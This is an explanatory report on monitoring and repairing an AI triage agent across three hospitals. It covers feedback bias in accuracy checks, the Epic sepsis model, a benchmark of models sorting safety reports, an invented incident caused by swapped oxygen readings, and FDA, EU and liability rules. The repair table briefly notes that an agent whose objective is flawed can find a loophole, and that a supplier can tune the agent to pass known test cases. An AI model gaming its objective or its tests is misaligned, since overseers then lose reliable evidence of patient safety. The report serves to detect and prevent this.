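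*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this effect in a simulation where the model's real accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of correct alerts was about 65% too low. Staff who believed that figure might have switched off a tool that was preventing illness.

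Delayed care can make a triage error look like an accurate prediction. Suppose the agent predicts that 4% of one group of patients at Hospital C will deteriorate, leaves them waiting for hours, and 4% do. If a doctor had seen them promptly, only 2% would have. The agent looks perfectly calibrated, but the wait caused half of the deteriorations. Retraining on such records would teach the agent that these patients are naturally at high risk. If early treatment had succeeded instead, retraining would teach it that a dangerous group is safe. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes this second problem as "updating away useful signals".

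Patients who got no early treatment do not represent the rest, because staff mostly leave low-risk patients untreated. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that monitors can still check the predictions on untreated patients alone if they compare patients with the same predicted risk and one of two conditions holds. Either the recorded information must account for why staff treated some patients and not others, or any hidden difference between treated and untreated patients must stay constant over time.

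The method weakens as staff come to trust the software, because they leave fewer patients untreated. Suppose the software predicts a 10% risk for each of 1,000 patients, but the true risk has risen to 15%. If staff leave 500 untreated, the monitors see about 75 illnesses instead of the expected 50, a clear difference. If staff leave only 50 untreated, the monitors see seven or eight instead of five, which could easily be chance.

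Another method gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. If staff leave one in five patients of a certain kind untreated, each untreated patient of that kind counts five times. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points out that the hospital network must learn these proportions in a separate study after launch, and can begin monitoring only when that study ends.

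Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many illnesses the software prevented and add them back:

true share of correct alerts = observed share + illnesses prevented ÷ patients flagged

In the example, that gives 4% + 60/1,000 = 10%. The correction recovered the true figures in simulations, but it depends on a good estimate of how well the treatment works. It also applies only to software that makes one prediction per patient and affects care only through its alerts. A triage agent meets neither condition, because it keeps reassessing patients and each one it moves forward makes someone without an alert wait longer.

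The most trustworthy evidence would come from periods when the agent's output is hidden from nurses, because its advice could not then affect patients' outcomes, although the nurses' own treatment still would. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding a tool may put patients at risk once staff rely on it. The example network already runs one shift in 20 without the agent, for training, and could collect this evidence during those shifts at no extra risk. Those shifts would include about 100 critically ill patients a year. An agent that finds 95% of such patients would miss about five of them, and one that had slipped to 85% would miss about 15. A year of these shifts could therefore reveal a large decline, but not a small one.

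### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already used a prediction model that performed much worse than they had reason to expect. In 2018 Epic, which makes electronic record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

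Epic disputed the study, partly over how to define a case of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise. The Michigan team also excluded warnings that came after a clinician had acted. Because the model used antibiotics as an input, it could score well by predicting sepsis after a doctor had started treatment, which would give the doctor no new information.

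In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital system can train on its own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the old version at all four systems.

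The model still raised many false alarms. With the threshold set to find 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The score needed to reach that sensitivity varied from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a threshold copied from one hospital could fail badly at another. Without a blood count, the model also gives no reliable score in the first hour, when a triage agent has to make its first decision. At Michigan, the researchers had to exclude 30% of the sepsis cases for that reason. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

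The feedback problem partly affected even this careful test. The researchers identified sepsis partly by orders for antibiotics and cultures, which a warning may itself prompt, so some warnings would look correct because staff had responded to them. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would not count as a case. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that warnings added few cases to the count, but this is little help in judging how many cases were missed. The example network's measure of critical illness has the same weakness.

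### Language models that sort safety reports

Staff also write reports when something goes wrong, and safety experts read them to decide which events the law requires the hospital to report. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do this sorting. It gave 15 models 5,074 invented reports based on Minnesota's list of 29 reportable events. Some reports were complete, and some left out a decisive fact that the model could ask for. In others the law was unclear, so the right answer was to refer the case to a person.

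| Correct decisions | Complete reports | Missing fact | Unclear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6% | 92.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.8% | 89.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 88.7% | 7.8% |

GPT-5 failed on nearly all the unclear cases, but its overall accuracy was still 90.2% because those cases made up only 5% of the test. It called 72% of the unclear cases reportable. Most of the other models also leaned towards reporting when they should have asked for help. That is safer than dropping a report, but it could overload safety staff with cases that don't need their attention. Three models with special medical training almost never asked for the missing fact.

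Two safety experts agreed with the intended answer in 87 of the 90 cases they checked, so the test seems sound. But real reports are messier. The models also got missing facts from a program that held the answers, while a hospital's system would have to search the patient's record. The test concerned legal reporting in one state and did not measure whether a model can recognise a triage error.

A network could reasonably let a current model rank reports for its safety staff, provided that a person also reads a random sample of those ranked lowest. The network should not use the model behind the triage agent for this, because that model may miss the same warning sign in a report that it missed in the patient. Ranking reports also cannot detect cases that nobody reported, such as that of a patient who died at home after leaving Hospital C.

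## Correcting errors for patients and in the system

Once staff confirm that the agent made an error, they should help the patient before they fix the software. No network has yet had to do this with a triage agent. The evidence comes from regulators' rules on software changes, general liability law and a survey of research agents. The incident and the other worked examples use invented figures.

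### Helping the patient

If the patient is still in the hospital, a nurse takes new readings, since the old ones may have caused the error. The nurse sets a new triage level without looking at the agent's, and calls a doctor if the patient needs one.

People already at home are harder to help. The threshold rule for escalating patients also works for recalling them. Suppose a needless return visit does 1 point of harm, a needless phone call does 0.1 points, and missing a critically ill patient does 200. A call is worthwhile if the person's risk is above about 1 in 2,000, and a return visit if it is above about 1 in 200. Staff should therefore phone many people, starting with those at highest risk, and bring back only some of them. A voicemail doesn't count as reaching someone. If a high-risk patient doesn't answer, staff should try the emergency contact and then ask an ambulance crew or the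 police to visit.

Reversing a mistaken transfer is not always safer, because the journey back is also risky. Suppose the agent relies on an old duty roster and sends the woman with abdominal pain from C to B, which has no surgeon that night. The transfer centre notices when she is 20 minutes from C and 35 minutes from A. C can give her blood but can't operate for hours, while A can do both. The crew should drive on to A if they can keep her stable for 35 minutes, and otherwise go to the nearest hospital that can give blood.

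The doctor responsible for the patient should explain the error in person, or by phone if the patient has gone home. The doctor might say, "The computer that sets the order of patients misread your oxygen level. You waited 50 minutes longer than you should have, and we don't yet know whether that harmed you." The doctor should have this conversation without waiting for the technical investigation to finish, and should call again when it does.

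It is less clear whether to tell patients whose triage level a nurse corrected within a minute. Telling them is honest and might uncover harm that staff missed, but it could alarm people whose care never changed. A reasonable rule is to tell everyone whose care the error delayed or altered, and to answer anyone else who asks. Fear of lawsuits can discourage even these disclosures. Most US states have laws that keep a doctor's expression of sympathy out of court, but many of those laws do not protect an admission of fault.

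### Finding other patients with the same error

One confirmed error may be the first sign of a fault that has affected other patients. The network should search for every decision at all three hospitals that used the faulty reading, rule or version, whether or not the patient was harmed. The search should include decisions made before the suspected cause occurred, since the fault may be older.

Staff can then correct the faulty input and rerun the agent on each visit. If the triage level changes, a clinician reviews the case. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA similarly asks suppliers whether they will rerun past patients' data on an updated model and tell patients about clinically meaningful differences.

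Rerunning triage with corrected data won't find every patient affected by an error. If nobody measured a patient's oxygen, there is no correct value to enter, so staff have to treat that patient as possibly affected. A rerun also misses patients who waited longer because someone else was wrongly upgraded, so staff also have to check the other patients in the queue and anyone who lost a bed or an ambulance to the upgraded patient.

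### What the log must hold

The search depends on a log that lets staff reconstruct each decision. Every entry needs:

- the readings exactly as the agent received them, with the time and the source of each
- the queue, bed counts and ambulance positions at that moment
- the version of the model, its instructions, its thresholds and its weights
- the estimated risk, the plans the agent compared and their scores
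- the action it took, and who saw, approved or reversed it

The log must keep the original reading even after someone corrects the patient's record. Otherwise a rerun would use the corrected value, and the agent's original decision would seem to make no sense. The log should also keep the agent's original answer, because a rerun may not reproduce it. The network's contract should require the supplier to keep old versions of the agent available.

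Storage is not a serious obstacle. If the agent sees 548 patients a day and rechecks each one every five minutes for four hours, it makes about 26,000 entries daily. At 10 kilobytes each, they would fill less than 100 gigabytes a year.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Fault it fits | Speed | New error it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to manual triage | Any fault, including one nobody understands yet | Minutes | Nurses miss patients the agent would have found |
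| Return to an earlier version | A fault that came with an update to the agent | Minutes to hours | Old faults come back, or the old version misreads newer data |
| Change a threshold | Risk estimates that are consistently too low or too high | Hours to days | More false upgrades, or more missed illness in other groups |
| Add a hard limit | One dangerous pattern that is easy to recognise | Days | The limit catches people for whom the reading is normal |
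| Correct the data feed | Missing, late or misplaced readings | Hours to days | Other software that relied on the faulty format stops working |
| Retrain the model | A lasting change in patients or practice | Weeks to months | Worse predictions for groups the old model handled well |
| Change the objective | The agent's score improves while patients do worse | Months | The agent finds a new loophole |

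Manual triage limits the harm while staff look for the cause. A quick fix to the wrong part of the system can cause harm elsewhere. Suppose the agent underestimates the risk for four patients a day at C, and the network responds by lowering the risk threshold everywhere. In the earlier threshold example, that would falsely escalate 81 more people a day across the network.

A hard limit is more precise, but it still needs exceptions. If the agent must assign level 1 or 2 to everyone with an oxygen saturation below 92%, it will upgrade some people with chronic lung disease every time they come in, because their usual reading is about 90%.

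Retraining can't fix a bad objective, and a model retrained on records from the faulty period can learn the same fault.

### How rarely research agents recover from errors

Software can make some repairs itself by retrying a failed step a limited number of times, undoing a half-finished action, stopping use of a broken component or switching to a restricted safe mode. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) looked for such features in 49 studies of health-care agents built on language models, published between October 2023 and June 2025.

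Of the 49 systems Vatsal and colleagues assessed, only two, or about 4%, had fully implemented error recovery. About 12% let a person approve or redirect the agent partway through a task. None had full drift detection, and only one had a partial form. Two of the systems were built for triage, one of them around the Korean triage scale, and the assessment found no error recovery or human checkpoints in either.

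The survey covers research prototypes that predate the current models, and commercial products may do better. The reviewers also scored strictly, counting a feature as absent if a paper mentioned it but neither described how it worked nor tested it. Their definition of error recovery mainly covers software failures, such as a tool that stops responding, so an agent could meet it and still assign a breathless patient the wrong triage level.

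### Stopping one hospital or all three

The network should stop the agent at just the affected hospital when the cause is local and someone has checked that the other two don't share it. It should stop the agent at all three when the fault lies in a shared model or data source, or when the danger is serious and nobody knows the cause.

The decision whether to stop the agent often comes before the cause of an error is certain. In the earlier example of advice to nurses, the agent cut the number of critically ill patients missed each year from 400 to 155. A and B have 90% of the visits, so without the agent they would miss about 0.6 more patients a day. If a shared fault would make them miss three more a day, stopping the agent there is better when the chance that they share the fault is above 20%.

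A short pause while staff check adds little risk. Pausing the agent at A and B for half an hour would lead to about one extra missed patient in every 80 pauses. The network can also let the agent keep suggesting triage levels while nurses decide, as long as the nurses know which readings to distrust.

### An incident at Hospital C

About four patients a day arrive at C so breathless that staff give them oxygen at once. Staff record their oxygen saturation before and after, and the agent reads the first value. One Tuesday, an update to the software that collects C's vital signs swaps the two fields. The agent now reads 95% for a patient who arrived at 86% and improved with oxygen. When there is only one reading, the software copies it into both fields, so no value is missing and the agent has no reason to abstain.

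| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 06:00 | C installs the update. |
| Thursday 06:00 | A daily report flags that nurses have raised the agent's level for five of eight patients who needed oxygen. They usually do so for one in 20. |
| 06:10 | The nurse in charge compares a monitor showing 86% with the agent's log, which shows 95%. She switches the agent off at C. A and B restrict it to suggestions. |
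| 06:15 | Nurses at C recheck everyone waiting, breathless patients first. The transfer centre phones about C's ambulances and reserved beds. |
| 06:40 | A and B find no mismatch in their own readings and confirm that they don't have the update. They block it and restore the agent's authority. |
| 07:30 | A search of C's decisions, starting a week before the update, finds seven patients with too low a level, all since Tuesday. Nurses had corrected five. Of the other two, one is on a ward at A and one has gone home. |
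| 07:40 | A doctor at A examines the patient there. A doctor at C phones the man at home, who is worse, and sends an ambulance. |
| 11:00 | C goes back to the previous version of the vital-signs software. |
| 13:00 | Staff send 300 invented pairs of readings through the repaired feed and rerun the 110 visits since the update. The agent now puts all eight breathless patients at level 2. |
| Friday 13:00 | After a day in silent mode, the agent starts suggesting levels at C. |
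| The next Friday | After another 28 breathless patients without a mismatch, the network restores the agent's full authority at C. |

The daily report worked because it grouped overrides by type of patient. If nurses normally correct one such patient in 20, chance would produce five or more corrections among eight patients about once in 65,000. A chart of all overrides would have shown a rise from about nine to 13 over the two days, which could easily be chance.

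Returning the agent to an earlier version would not have helped, because the agent had not changed. Retraining it on the swapped readings could have taught it that 95% was dangerous.

Checking the readings themselves could have found the fault sooner. If four of C's 55 daily patients usually have low oxygen, a day with none happens by chance about once every two months. An alarm for such days would have gone off on Wednesday morning, before the man went home at ten. The network should add that alarm at all three hospitals.

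The 300 invented readings need to cover every monitor and every way staff enter a value, since readings from one monitor could miss a fault in another. The 28 live patients add only a little evidence because, by the rule of three, they can rule out only a fault that affects more than about one in nine breathless patients.

### Testing every repair again

A repaired system needs to be tested again, even when the repair restores old software, because the hospital may have changed since that software was last used. The amount of testing should depend on what the repair affects. A corrected data feed needs to be tested with invented readings, a rerun of past visits and a short period in silent mode. A retrained model can behave differently for any patient, so it has to be tested again on past records, written cases and the simulator, and then run for a full period in silent mode.

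The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent version. Suppose each update may lose up to one percentage point of sensitivity compared with the version before it. Five updates could each pass while sensitivity fell from 95% to 90%, and the network would miss 200 critically ill patients a year instead of 100. If each update also had to stay within one point of the original, sensitivity could not fall below 94%.

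The incident's records should become test cases for every later version of the agent. The testers should hide some of them from the supplier, because a supplier that knows all the cases can tune the agent to pass them.

### How the FDA and the EU treat updates

In the US, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the supplier get some changes authorised in advance. The plan describes the changes, the tests each one must pass, and their benefits and risks. The FDA reissued its guidance on these plans in August 2025, and Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorised them in all three of its main device review pathways.

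A plan for the triage agent could cover retraining to reduce false upgrades without losing sensitivity, or accepting readings from a new make of oxygen monitor. The device must stay within its intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a supplier retrains software that detects when intensive care patients become unstable, and finds that it can now predict instability. The plan covered the retraining, but adding the claim that the software predicts instability requires a new submission.

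If a version fails its planned tests and the supplier can't resolve the failure, the supplier must record the failure and not release the version. Departing from the plan generally makes the device unlawful to sell, even in an emergency, when a supplier may want to send out an untested repair. The hospital can switch the agent off without asking the FDA, which gives the supplier time to test the repair. The FDA also asks suppliers whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version, and how users will see which version produced a result.

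Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law. Recital 128 applies this to changes that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, and to changes in the system's intended purpose. Letting an agent approved for advice reorder the patient queue by itself would probably count as a new purpose.

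The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider specified the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them. Recital 128 describes these systems as adapting automatically, so the exception may not cover a supplier that retrains its model and installs the new version by hand. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, and the law firm Bird & Bird both describe the exception for medical devices without that limit in their summaries of the EU guidance *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). A supplier should get its assessor's view before relying on the exception.

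Changes to an agent that is also a medical device face a second test under the EU's device rules. According to OpenRegulatory's summary of *MDCG 2025-6*, a change can be significant under one set of rules and not the other. Bird & Bird expects the two sets of rules to be hard to align. But RAPS reports that changes covered by the first assessment should not count as changes to the certified device either.

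### Who answers for an error

Suppose the man C sent home suffers lasting lung damage and sues. The company that made the vital-signs software swapped the fields, C installed the update without checking the fields, the agent's developer had built no check for implausibly normal readings, and a nurse did not override the triage level. No court has yet had to divide responsibility for an autonomous triage agent's error.

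The nurse is the least connected to the fault. Courts usually ask whether a clinician acted as a reasonable colleague would have, but they have no settled standard for supervising an agent that sets triage levels itself. If she saw that the man was struggling to breathe and did nothing, she could be liable whatever the screen showed. But if she had 40 patients and no warning, the stronger case is against the people who designed her job.

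A US hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, but an agent is not an employee. If no staff were negligent, the man might have to prove that the hospital itself was, for example because it installed an update without testing it. He could also try to sue the hospital under EMTALA if his low triage level kept him from getting a proper examination. Courts have generally not allowed EMTALA suits against individual doctors.

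Claims against a developer depend partly on how its product reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a device that the FDA had cleared because it was similar to an older one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that full FDA approval of a high-risk device blocks many such claims. States also differ on whether software counts as a product, which determines whether a patient can use product liability law or must prove negligence.

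The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. A hospital that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can take on the manufacturer's liability. It is still unclear how courts will apply this to an agent that retrains on a hospital's own records.

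Contracts can determine who ultimately pays, but they can't remove the patient's right to sue. Before the agent starts work, the network should settle who tests updates from other suppliers, who can order the agent to be stopped and who pays for recalls. The network also needs the right to use the full log in court, because the log contains much of the evidence about the supplier's product and the supplier may control it.
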